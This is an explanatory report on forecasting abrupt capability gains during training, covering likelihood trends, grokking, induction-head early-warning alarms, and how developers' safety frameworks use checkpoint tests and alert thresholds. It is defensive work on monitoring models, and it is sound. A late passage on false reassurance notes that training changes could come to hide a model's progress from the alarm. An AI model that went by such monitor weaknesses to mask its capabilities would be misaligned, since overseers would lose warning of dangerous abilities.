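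The training run already produces the checkpoints, so the only extra compute goes to testing them. Testing for memorization can take a lot, because running a model over text takes about a third of the compute of training on it. Testing the full training set at seven checkpoints would have taken more compute than the training itself, so Biderman and colleagues used only the first 64 tokens of each sequence. Measuring answer likelihood on a fixed set of tasks takes far less. A thousand questions and answers averaging 500 tokens each would add less than a millionth to the compute of a trillion-token run.

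A developer who is 58 percent of the way through the 12-billion-weight Pythia run and has no smaller models can get a recall of 0.711 from the current checkpoint with almost no extra compute. To get 0.795, the developer would have to train the 6.9-billion-weight model from scratch, which would take as much compute as another 58 percent of the large run. The large run's next checkpoint, at 72 percent, has a recall of 0.809. Starting a new small model at this point would therefore make little sense, even though small models do better at equal compute.

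For a warning, the more important drawback is the delay. Pretraining the larger OLMo 3 model took 44.5 days. The first 30 percent of the tokens would have taken about 17 days, which is more than 30 percent of the time, because the team used only half of the processors for the first 9.5 days. A within-run forecast that needs that much data can't warn about anything that happens earlier, so the developer would have to rely on small models until then.

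### Combining the two trends

The simplest way to combine two forecasts is to give more weight to the more certain one. Suppose the small models give a forecast of 4 trillion tokens for the crossing, with a standard error of 2 trillion, and the run's curve gives 3 trillion, with a standard error of 1 trillion. If their errors are independent, weighting each forecast by the inverse of its squared error gives 3.2 trillion, with a standard error of about 0.9 trillion. In practice, the errors will probably be correlated, which would make the combined interval too narrow. For example, both forecasts may use the same likelihood-to-success map, and both may fail to account for a late change in the training data.

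Small models can also help estimate the floor. In the worked example, a developer with checkpoints from 100 billion to 1 trillion tokens could fit curves with exponents from 0.46 to 0.55, which put the crossing anywhere from 7 to 21 trillion tokens. If smaller models in the same family showed that the exponent was between 0.48 and 0.52, that range would narrow to about 8 to 13 trillion.

Choshen and colleagues found some support for limiting the fit in this way. Across most model families, the exponent for tokens and the size of the token term were closely related, so the formula's parameters don't all seem to be independent. The main exceptions were families trained on the same data several times. But the exponents differed considerably between families, so a developer should take them from models with the same architecture and data. These exponents also come from general loss, and nobody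 has shown that the exponents for answer likelihood on a hard task stay the same as models grow.

NeuNeu, the network that forecasts benchmark accuracy, already combines the two sources by learning from other runs and then using the new run's early results. For an ability the model still lacks, the best choice depends on what the developer needs to know:

| Question | Better source | Reason |
|---|---|---|
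| Is the planned model likely to gain the ability? | Separate models, with several seeds per size | The forecast is ready before the run, and repeated seeds show the odds of success |
| What will this run's final loss be? | The run itself, after about 30% of training | The remaining extrapolation is short, and the checkpoints reflect this seed and these settings |
| When will this run reach the crossing point? | The run itself, with the curve's exponent from smaller models | Timing varies with seed and size, but small models may narrow the range |
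| What pass rate does a given likelihood imply? | Separate models that already have some success | The run has no successes to fit before the first pass |
| Which skills usually come first? | Separate models | The order is more consistent between models than the timing |
| Will this seed succeed where others fail? | The run's own answer likelihood | Other runs give only the odds, though nobody has shown how early likelihood reveals the outcome |

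## Can an abrupt gain in ability be forecast within a run?

Extrapolating answer likelihood can forecast an ability only if the likelihood has already started to change. Some abilities barely affect a model's predictions until just before they appear, so a developer who tracks only answer likelihood would get almost no warning. In very small models, one researcher got earlier warning by measuring a component inside the network that forms before the ability does. This method requires knowing which component to measure, and nobody knows that for most dangerous abilities.

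### Grokking

Some sudden gains disappear when researchers replace a pass-fail score with a continuous one, but grokking doesn't. In grokking, a network memorizes its training examples and then, much later, abruptly learns the general rule. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small network on half of the problems in division modulo 97, arithmetic in which numbers wrap around after 96. The network got almost every training problem right in under 1,000 steps. It showed very little sign of solving the other half before step 100,000 and needed close to a million steps to master it.

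On average, the held-out answers became less likely from about step 100 until about step 100,000, and only then became more likely. For most of the time before the ability appeared, a developer extending the trend would have wrongly concluded that the network was moving away from it.

Grokking experiments usually repeat a small dataset many times, while large language models are trained on most of their text only about once. In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for grokking in ten checkpoints of OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion weights. They paired groups of training texts with similar benchmark questions. In each pair, the loss on the texts levelled off well before the model began to answer the questions correctly. However, they had sorted the questions by the checkpoint from which the model always answered them correctly, which makes a sharp rise in accuracy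 within each group almost inevitable. The study is therefore stronger evidence that training loss is a poor guide to when an ability will appear than it is evidence that large models grok.

OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, and Li and colleagues also tracked which experts (groups of weights) it used for each text. These routes through the experts became more alike across texts as benchmark scores improved, even after the loss on those texts had stopped falling. But two measures that both change steadily over ten checkpoints will correlate strongly whether or not one predicts the other.

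### Induction heads

An induction head is a component that lets a model continue a pattern from earlier in the same text. It works with a previous-token head, a component in an earlier layer that records, at each position, which token came just before. Given the text "A B C A", the induction head uses those records to find that "B" followed the first "A", and makes "B" more probable as the next token.

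*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied 34 models during training. It measured how much lower the loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th, which shows how well a model uses earlier text. The difference was below 0.15 nats until about 2.5 billion tokens of training, reached about 0.4 nats by 5 billion, and then stayed there. Induction heads formed during the same period. Loss is a continuous measure, so a pass-fail cut-off can't explain the jump. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) cites other work in which sharp gains also persisted on continuous measures.

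One-layer models never made the jump, because the circuit needs two layers. When Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that a single head could use the previous token directly, one-layer models made the jump too, and deeper models made it earlier. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that removing a head from a finished model shows only that the finished model needs it. The effect of the architecture change is stronger evidence that the circuit causes the gain.

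During the jump, some individual answers became more likely and others less likely. In a passage from Harry Potter, the model got better at completing "Dursleys", which had appeared before. It got worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both previous times. A developer tracking only a few reference answers could see some of them become less likely just as the model gains the ability.

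Likelihood can also stay flat before an abrupt gain in ability. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), small models were trained to choose the correct label from two in the prompt. They first learned to pick one of the two at random, which would keep the correct label's probability near one half and give a developer no trend to extrapolate. Then the loss suddenly fell almost to zero as induction circuits formed, and accuracy reached 99.99 percent.

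### Can a developer see the change coming?

An abrupt gain in ability can result from gradual changes inside the network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a one-layer network does addition modulo 113. The network turns each number into rotations around a circle at five frequencies, then combines the rotations to get the answer. The researchers went back over the training run and measured the loss with only those five frequencies kept, and again with them removed. Both measures changed steadily before accuracy on held-out problems jumped, after about 10,000 passes through the data. The network had been developing the general method while memorized answers still dominated its output, and accuracy jumped when training removed the memorized answers.

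Nanda and colleagues needed the finished network to find the five frequencies, so no one could have used the same measures as a warning during that run. Previous-token heads are more useful for this because researchers already know what they do and can measure them in any transformer (the standard type of language model) from the first checkpoint.

For induction heads, a developer can even make a rough forecast before training starts. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted this formula:

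$$\text{steps until induction heads form} \approx \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\, C^{0.62}}$$

*B* is the number of text sequences in a batch and *C* is the number of tokens in each. When the batch size doubles, the heads form after 23 percent fewer steps but 55 percent more tokens. The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.986 with the observed times for models with 50 million to 7 billion weights. Model size made no significant difference.

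Aoyama and colleagues also found that the heads never formed when the context was 16 tokens or fewer, or when repetitions in the text were too unreliable. If a repeated token had only a one-in-ten chance of being followed by the same token as before, no heads formed, however often tokens recurred.

The formula gives the same forecast for every seed, so it can't be used to predict which of several otherwise identical runs will jump first. Researchers also fitted it to many runs in which they had already seen the heads form, and a developer worried about a new dangerous ability has no such runs.

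### Thirty runs that differ only in seed

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* tries to predict when the jump will happen in individual runs. It is a preprint by a single researcher, Gunner Levi Howe, who trained 30 very small, two-layer networks on one graphics card, with identical settings but different random seeds. The networks learned an artificial language in which each token depends on the one before it and stretches of text repeat at irregular distances. The event to forecast was when a network's advantage in predicting repeated random tokens reached 2 nats, which makes them about seven times as probable. All 30 networks reached this threshold between steps 5,650 and 7,400.

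Howe also set up 15 runs in which the model could not learn to copy. Ten used the same language without any repetition, so training never rewarded copying. The other five used one-layer networks, which can't form the circuit. Any alarm in these runs must be false, so they can be used to count false alarms.

The alarm sounded when a measure of previous-token attention in the first layer reached 0.10. The time of the alarm had a rank correlation of 0.977 with the time of the event. The alarm came a median of 975 steps before the event, or about 15 percent of the training up to that point. It preceded the event in all 30 runs and never sounded in the 15 blocked runs.

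For comparison, Howe tried an alarm based on training loss, choosing its threshold with hindsight to get the best possible result. This alarm ranked the runs exactly as well, with a correlation of 0.977. But the loss mostly reflected the jump as it happened, so the median notice was only 50 steps, and in at least one run the alarm went off 25 steps after the jump.

Copying improved slightly before the jump, but this early improvement had almost no correlation with the timing of the jump (−0.03), so it did not help predict which runs would jump first. Because the copying score is calculated from the probabilities of the correct tokens, the early improvement is the closest thing in the study to a trend in answer likelihood.

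Howe turned the alarm into a forecast by using the first 15 seeds to set a 300-step interval centred 975 steps after the alarm. The interval was meant to contain 90 percent of events, and it contained all 15 in the remaining seeds. This is a small sample, and an interval that contained only 85 percent of events in the long run would still contain all 15 about one time in eleven.

The forecasts also look less impressive beside a simpler one. A developer who had seen these runs could predict before a new run that it would probably jump between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm narrowed that 1,750-step interval about sixfold, but the simpler forecast was available thousands of steps earlier.

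### Blind tests and a language built to cause false alarms

An alarm tuned on one set of runs may fail on the next. Howe therefore fixed and published each rule before starting the runs used to test it.

| Test | What changed | Events inside the forecast interval | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out seeds (not blind) | Only the seed | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| First blind test | Wider network, less repetition | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
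| Second blind test | New version of the language | 9 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| Third blind test | New learning rate, with a revised rule | 5 of 5 | None |

The original blocked runs turned out to be easy to forecast correctly. A network needs previous-token heads to predict the first language only when the text repeats, so the heads never formed in the runs without repetition. Howe had expected them to form anyway. The next runs therefore used a language in which the previous token helps with ordinary prediction, which makes previous-token heads useful even to networks that can never learn to copy.

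The alarm failed in this language, sounding in all 10 blocked runs. Howe then required two signals at the same evaluation, the previous-token score and some early improvement in copying. This combined alarm gave no false alarms in either language. In 10 runs that learned to copy, it ranked the event times perfectly and sounded a median of 1,900 steps before the event. The copying score alone also gave brief false alarms in 2 of 10 runs, so neither signal was enough by itself.

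Even if an early rise in answer likelihood can't predict when an ability will jump, it might help confirm that an internal signal relates to that ability and not to something else the network is learning.

The revised rule in the third blind test came from an experiment that broke the original one. Halving the learning rate made the gap between the alarm and the event 2.27 times longer, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times longer, so a fixed wait of 975 steps can't work in general. Across 80 runs with different settings, the alarm tended to sound at about the same fraction of the way to the event, with a median of 84 percent. That gives

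$$t_{\text{event}} \approx 1.19 \times t_{\text{alarm}}$$

with an interval from 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm's step. An alarm at step 10,000 would mean an event at about step 11,900, and probably between 11,100 and 13,600. If the same rule held in a large run at constant speed, an alarm on day 20 would give the developer a little under four days' notice, and perhaps only two.

Howe found this rule by looking back over the 80 runs, so the five blind runs are the only fair test of it. Nobody knows why the fraction is about 84 percent, or whether it would be the same for another ability. The blind tests also changed settings only between runs, so they didn't test what happens when a developer lowers the learning rate after the alarm, which could delay the event.

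### How should an alarm be scored?

Correlation is not enough to judge an alarm, because one that sounded at the exact moment of every event would have a perfect correlation but give no warning. Howe had planned to compare the two alarms by correlation alone, reported that they tied at 0.977, and then added lead time to the standard.

A useful score also needs runs that never acquire the ability, because otherwise an alarm that always goes off early would score well. Under Howe's rules, the event is defined in advance, each run gets one alarm, and a late alarm counts as zero notice. The threshold must be chosen using separate runs, with false alarms in at most 5 percent of those that lack the ability. Runs that merely stopped too soon to acquire the ability are poor controls, because an alarm in one of them may be correct.

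Howe reports no false alarms from the suitably combined signal in 33 blocked runs, but a sample that small is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 9 percent. At that rate, most alarms would be false if only a small share of runs gained the ability.

The preprint also reports 466 grokking runs in which promising alarms failed under this kind of scoring. One alarm combined several signals and gave a median notice of 10,400 steps, or 60 percent of the delay before the network generalized. The median notice fell to zero when Howe tested the alarm on runs with altered training, because the alteration had changed the signals it used to avoid false alarms. Another alarm had given 34,200 steps of notice but then sounded in new runs that never generalized, because it had mostly detected the researcher's changes to the training.

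*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) reports even longer notice. The method updates the network on two batches of training data in one order, repeats this in the opposite order, and measures how far apart the resulting weights are. It issues a warning when this difference exceeds both ten times its early level and a fixed minimum. On SCAN, a test of turning simple commands into sequences of actions, 12 of 13 runs grokked. The warning preceded grokking in 11 of those 12, by as much as 97 percent of the run.

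But these alarms are little help in predicting when a network will generalize. In all 11 runs they went off between steps 700 and 3,000, while the networks generalized anywhere from step 1,700 to step 115,000. Two runs with the same learning rate both triggered the alarm at step 1,500, but one generalized at step 4,000 and the other at step 16,000. Xu fits a close relation between lead time (the steps from alarm to generalization) and the step at which the network generalizes. But when the alarm always comes early, the two numbers are nearly equal, so they will track each other almost automatically.

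Xu also reports no false positives in six control runs, but this means that none of the controls grokked, not that none set off the alarm. In earlier experiments on modular arithmetic, the same measure grew 30- to 50-fold in controls that never grokked, well above the tenfold growth that is part of the alarm's threshold. Changing the measure during training sped up or delayed grokking on some tasks, so it may well be involved in the process, but that doesn't make it a reliable alarm.

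### Why public checkpoints can't settle it

Howe found that previous-token heads appeared before copying in two public model suites, Pythia and the first two generations of OLMo. At 1 billion tokens, OLMo 2 already had the heads but could not copy. It could copy by the next public checkpoint that Howe tested, at 21 billion tokens, so the gap between the two could be almost anything up to 20 billion tokens.

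Researchers can also miss the event entirely when checkpoints are this far apart. Aoyama and colleagues used only Pythia because the first OLMo checkpoint comes at about 4 billion tokens, and they expected the jump to be over by then. The first OLMo generation met Howe's criterion for copying at 12 billion tokens but not at 8 billion. The two studies define the event differently, and the available checkpoints are too sparse to show exactly how the definitions relate.

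More frequent checkpoints would not make up for the shortage of repeated runs. All five sets of Pythia checkpoints that Howe tested had made the jump by the same checkpoint, at about 2.1 billion tokens, so there were no differences in timing to predict. DataDecide's three seeds per setting are too few, because an uninformative alarm would put three runs in the right order by chance one time in six. No public suite includes matching runs built to lack a particular ability, so none can be used to count false alarms properly.

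### From copying to dangerous abilities

Howe's result covers one ability in two-layer networks trained on artificial languages, and researchers had already identified that ability's precursor. Induction heads also form very early, perhaps 1 to 2 percent of the way through a large run. A skill such as writing attack code would probably depend on many components that develop at different times. To forecast such a skill, the developer would first have to find a component that reliably develops before it.

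Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, offer a possible way to look for precursors without naming the skill first. They split each change in the loss on a single token into parts, one for each of several directions in which the weights moved. To a first approximation, the part for direction *b* is

$$\langle b, \nabla L \rangle \, \langle b, \theta_{t+1} - \theta_t \rangle$$

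where ∇*L* is the slope of the loss and *θ* is the weights. They then grouped tokens whose loss fell at similar times along the same direction.

The test case was a small network learning to add three-digit numbers. When the researchers grouped tokens by their ordinary loss curves, the groups separated the digit positions but missed the skill of carrying a one. Only 51 percent of the tokens in the best group for carrying involved a carry. That share was 97 percent when the researchers split the loss by direction. About a third of the groups from the split loss improved suddenly after the average loss had levelled off, compared with none of the groups from the ordinary curves.

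Plotting the likelihood of each answer separately avoids averaging over different tasks, but a single answer can depend on several skills, so its likelihood can change smoothly even when one of those skills improves abruptly. Kangaslahti and colleagues' method can't yet give early warning of such a gain, because they used checkpoints from the whole run to choose the directions. They applied it only to three-layer networks, and the calculation takes much more compute for large ones.

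Evidence from larger models is mostly retrospective as well. In *Triple Phase Transitions*, Nakagi, Tada and colleagues (2025) compared checkpoints of several models with about 7 billion weights. Benchmark accuracy first rose after 1 to 10 billion tokens, stagnated until about 300 billion, and then rose sharply. During the plateau, the models' internal activity became less useful for predicting recordings of human brain activity, so the models were still changing internally. But the researchers had one run and 18 to 28 checkpoints per model, and they set the boundaries between stages after seeing the whole curve.

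Kendiukhov argues that monitoring precursors would let developers intervene while a dangerous ability is forming instead of finding it afterwards. Testing that idea would require a set of small training runs in which some models learn a harmless stand-in for the ability and others can't. Researchers could prevent a model from learning the stand-in by removing the relevant training data, as Howe did. But the models have to be large enough to learn it when the data are present, or their failure to learn it wouldn't help test the alarm.

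## Do developers use checkpoints to watch for dangerous capabilities, and would likelihood help?

Leading developers test some of their models before training is complete, and in August 2026 OpenAI changed its training plans partly because of early evidence about a model in development. Developers' published rules mostly don't specify whether these tests should be pass-fail or continuous, so developers could use answer likelihood. It takes little compute and would be most useful for deciding when to run fuller tests, but it could do harm if a developer skipped those tests because the trend was flat.

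### What have the companies committed to?

Testing during training is an established idea in company safety policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, lists the timing and frequency of tests as a common element and gives "during training" as an example.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) comes closest to a warning system. It defines critical capability levels for weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research, at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Google uses "early warning evaluations" to judge how close a model is to each level, and sets "alert thresholds" to flag that a model may reach the level before the next full assessment. An alert threshold therefore depends on at least a rough forecast.

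Google fully assesses a new frontier model before first releasing it. For later versions, it compares checkpoints from the end of post-training runs with the last version it fully assessed. It looks at features such as size and general benchmark scores, and may add lighter versions of the early warning evaluations. Google also plans to manage risk on "various checkpoints" throughout development, but sets no interval for testing within a pretraining run. An alert threshold can draw on test results, expert assessments and other information, so Google could include a trend in answer likelihood but doesn't have to.

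The original plan was more explicit about lead time. Google DeepMind (2024) intended to test often enough to have notice before a model reached a critical level. If a model triggered an alert before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause further development or deployment, or take other steps, such as running more precise tests.

Anthropic used to tie its tests to compute. Its *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* describes testing frontier models, including partway through training, once they had reached four times the compute of the last model tested. A run planned at ten times that model's compute would have triggered a test 40 percent of the way through, and a run planned at three times would not have triggered one.

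An early version of the policy also mentioned a safety buffer of six times the compute. In October 2024, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish this buffer and had relied on observation and rough predictions. Its techniques couldn't give confident predictions. Anthropic thought this posed little risk while abilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but added that quantitative predictions might become necessary. Predicting across a sixfold increase in compute is like forecasting the end of a run when 17 percent of it is done. NeuNeu's accuracy forecasts covered almost the same distance, but only for tasks where its input already showed how the model's accuracy was changing.

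Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires a Risk Report every three to six months on all public models and some internal ones. If Anthropic determines that a model it uses internally could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has already analysed publicly, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. These deadlines depend on the calendar and on how Anthropic uses a model, not on how far training has progressed. Each report must include evaluation results, but Anthropic doesn't list trends over checkpoints as a requirement.

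Anthropic also writes that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a risk threshold, so a forecaster has no defined result that would count as passing it.

OpenAI has the clearest need for a warning during training. Its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that systems with "High" capability need safeguards before deployment, and that systems with "Critical" capability also need them during development. A test at the end of training would therefore come too late for a system that reaches the Critical level.

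OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes preliminary evidence that the company's then-unreleased model Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity, as well as a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold when it published the account on August 18. OpenAI announced its conclusion about Astra without giving test scores from successive checkpoints, so outsiders can't check whether a likelihood trend would have given an earlier warning.

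A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. That documentation could include a forecast of what the model will be able to do by the end of the next stage.

### What does the EU expect during training?

The EU's Code of Practice gives developers of the most advanced general-purpose models a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* contains the part on severe risks. Developers who sign the Code agree to run "lighter-touch" evaluations at trigger points throughout a model's life. They can define these points by time, training compute or stage of development, but must justify their choice. If the results are worrying, they should broaden the assessment or run a full one.

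The lighter tests don't have to meet the Code's usual standards for evaluations and can be automated. Measuring likelihood at regular checkpoints would seem to qualify, but developers choose which measure to use.

The Code also requires signatories to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. They can express the estimate as a probability distribution. They also have to include a safety margin that accounts for how accurate similar assessments have been. A developer relying on likelihood forecasts would therefore need to record them and compare them with what happened.

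The signatory has to act before proceeding if it is reasonably foreseeable that a model's risks will soon become unacceptable. A credible forecast could therefore create a duty to act before the model becomes dangerous. This is a good reason to make forecasts, but it could also discourage developers from making them.

An early warning is of little use if developers don't have to act on it. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria based on practice in other high-risk industries. The median score was 18 percent and the highest was 34 percent. Most companies used phrases such as "as appropriate" for major decisions like pausing development. Google and Anthropic have since revised their frameworks, so their scores may not apply to the current versions.

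Companies also have some incentive to stay vague. According to Stelling and colleagues, California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. A company that promised to test after every 500 billion tokens would be easier to fine than one that promised to test "as appropriate".

### Why are dangerous tasks harder to track than benchmarks?

Most of the forecasting evidence comes from models smaller than the ones these rules cover. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The largest training run in the five public suites, for the 70-billion-weight Apertus model, used about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, assuming six per weight per token.

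A bigger difference is that most dangerous-capability levels describe effects on the world, while a benchmark measures how many answers are correct. The table gives examples of what a developer could track by likelihood for Google's levels.

| Capability | What a model has to do to reach the critical level | What likelihood could track |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Help people with low to medium resources enough to cause additional severe harm | Answers to knowledge questions |
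| Cyberattacks | Help enough with high-impact attacks to cause additional severe harm | Known solutions to security exercises |
| Manipulation | Systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations | No obvious fixed answer |
| AI research | Speed up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates | Known solutions to small engineering tasks |

In each case, likelihood could at best track one component of the capability. The developer would then need a way to predict success from likelihood, as well as evidence about how that component relates to real harm.

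Multiple-choice tests of hazardous knowledge would be the easiest to track, because each question comes with a correct answer and several wrong ones. At every checkpoint, the developer could measure the gap in likelihood between the correct answer and the wrong ones, using the full text of each answer instead of its letter.

As a control, the developer could do a second training run with the hazardous material filtered out of the data. If the gap grew equally in both runs, it would probably reflect general scientific knowledge or skill at multiple-choice tests. If it grew only in the unfiltered run, the developer would have better evidence that the gap reflects hazardous knowledge. Even then, a model that knows the facts might not be able to guide someone through a difficult practical task.

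Tests of dangerous capabilities also tend to have few items, because experts have to write and check them. If a model passes 4 of 20 security tasks chosen at random from a much larger set, its pass rate on the whole set could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 44 percent. Likelihood measures performance on each of the 20 tasks more precisely, but it doesn't make them more representative of the larger set.

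Another problem is that a full reference solution to some tasks would itself be dangerous, so the developer has to restrict who can write, store and use it. If the solution leaks into the training data, its likelihood will rise because the model has memorized it. The EU Code lists proxy evaluations as one way to deal with classified material. A harmless proxy task that requires similar skills can have an ordinary reference answer, but the developer then has to show that progress on it predicts progress on the real task.

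For long tasks with tools, the developer could record one successful attempt and measure the likelihood of each action in it:

$$\log_2 P(\text{reference actions}) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log_2 p(a_t^{*} \mid h_t^{*})$$

Here *a*ₜ\* is the action at step *t*, and *h*ₜ\* is everything that came before it in the recorded attempt, including the tools' output. The model always continues from a history in which the earlier steps went well, so the measure doesn't test whether the model can recover from its own mistakes.

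Recovering from mistakes can make a model much more likely to complete a long task. If a model chooses an acceptable action 95 percent of the time and any mistake makes it fail, it will complete a 40-step task 13 percent of the time. A model that makes mistakes equally often but corrects half of them will succeed 36 percent of the time. Both models could give the recorded actions the same likelihood.

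Likelihood has one advantage with unfinished models. A pretraining checkpoint may fail a tool-using task only because it can't follow the instructions or use the right format, but a developer can still measure the probability it assigns to a correct solution. During reinforcement learning, which is when OpenAI paused in 2026, the model can usually attempt tasks itself, so its pass rate would probably be the better measure.

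### How much lead time does a developer need?

The necessary lead time depends on how often the developer measures the model and how long it takes to respond. If the developer wants to keep training in the meantime, then in the worst case

$$\text{lead time needed} = \text{time between measurements} + \text{time for full tests} + \text{time to add safeguards}$$

Likelihood measurements that take little compute shorten only the first part. Measuring daily instead of weekly would save up to six days, but it wouldn't speed up expert tests or security improvements.

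Adding safeguards can take a long time. OpenAI determined on August 7 that Astra might have Critical cyber capabilities. Eleven days later, it was still pausing a significant number of Astra workloads until it could move them to more secure systems. Monitoring the models also took roughly 20 percent as much compute as running them.

At the speed of the larger OLMo 3 run, two weeks of training covers about 2 trillion tokens. A team that needed two weeks to prepare and didn't want to pause training would have needed an alarm by about 3.5 trillion tokens into a 5.5-trillion-token pretraining run. The forecast would have to be accurate over more than a third of the run.

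The right response also depends on the danger. For models that could help with serious cyberattacks, Google recommends protection against insiders and well-resourced groups that aren't backed by a state. For models that could automate the work of any of its AI research teams, it recommends exceptional security even if this substantially slows innovation. A developer can't put that level of security in place during the last few days of a run.

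A developer that is willing to pause needs less lead time, because it only has to stop before the crossing point and can add the safeguards afterwards. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes how Anthropic originally committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. In its current policy, Anthropic argues that a pause by one company could let developers with weaker protections set the pace. It reserves the right to pause, but commits to delay only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors.

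### Where should the alarm threshold be?

The best threshold depends on the costs of a false alarm and a missed warning. Suppose a missed crossing would cause $100 million in damage. A pause with added safeguards costs $5 million and prevents 80 percent of the damage if it comes in time. Full tests cost $200,000, detect 90 percent of models that are about to cross, and wrongly flag 10 percent of the others. The developer pauses only if the tests flag the model.

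If *p* is the probability that the model will cross before the next scheduled test, the expected benefit of running full tests now, in millions of dollars, is

$$0.9p(80 - 5) - 0.1(1 - p)(5) - 0.2 = 68p - 0.7$$

Testing first has a positive expected benefit once the probability *p* exceeds about 1 percent. Pausing immediately has an expected benefit of 80*p* − 5, which is higher than that of testing first once *p* exceeds about 36 percent.

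| Probability of crossing before the next scheduled test | Best action |
|---|---|
| Below 1% | Continue training |
| 1% to 36% | Run full tests now, and pause if they flag the model |
| Above 36% | Pause now |

This favours using likelihood to trigger fuller tests. Suppose the probability of a crossing is 0.5 percent in a typical week. A likelihood alarm would catch 80 percent of crossings and sound in 10 percent of the other weeks. After an alarm, the probability of a crossing would be only 3.9 percent, but a full test would still be worthwhile because it costs so little compared with a missed crossing. On average, the alarm would gain about $200,000 a week before the small cost of measuring likelihood, whereas running full tests every week would lose about $360,000.

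A false-alarm rate that is too high for pausing a run can therefore be acceptable for starting a test. METR's template policies take a similar approach. *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* starts with low-cost, preliminary evaluations, and *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) sets separate trigger points for lighter and full evaluations.

The estimate of $200,000 assumes that the likelihood alarm and the full tests make unrelated mistakes. If they use the same tasks, both may miss the same ability, and the alarm will be worth less.

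### When would a quiet alarm be dangerous?

The same example shows how a likelihood trend could falsely reassure a developer. During mid-training, the weekly probability of crossing might rise to 3 percent, high enough to justify full tests every week. If the developer believes the alarm catches 80 percent of crossings and it doesn't sound, the estimated probability falls to 0.7 percent and the developer skips the test.

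But suppose the alarm really catches only 20 percent of crossings, because the ability appears abruptly or the new training data change the trend. The true probability is still 2.7 percent, and skipping the test costs the developer an average of $1.1 million. The developer would also struggle to notice the mistake, because estimating how many crossings an alarm catches requires past runs that crossed, and a new dangerous ability may have few or none.

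The alarm could also become less reliable once the developer starts to rely on it. If the team kept training changes partly because they didn't set off the alarm, it could unintentionally select ones that hide the model's progress from the measure by altering only the style of its solutions.

For more serious dangers, the lack of an alarm is even less reason to skip a test. If a missed crossing would cause $10 billion in damage and the other assumptions stayed the same, full tests would be worthwhile once the probability of a crossing reached about one in 10,000. With a weekly probability of 0.5 percent, even if the alarm that catches 80 percent of crossings doesn't go off, the probability falls only to about one in 900. The developer should run full tests every week, whatever the likelihood trend shows.

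More accurate forecasts would eventually allow smaller safety margins. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) describes quantitative risk assessment that would reduce the need for large margins as an important open area of research. Until a developer has tested its likelihood alarm on similar runs, it would be safer to fix a minimum schedule of full tests and use the alarm only to add tests or bring them forward. The developer could also respond to the alarm by starting slow preparations, such as security upgrades, before the full test results are ready.
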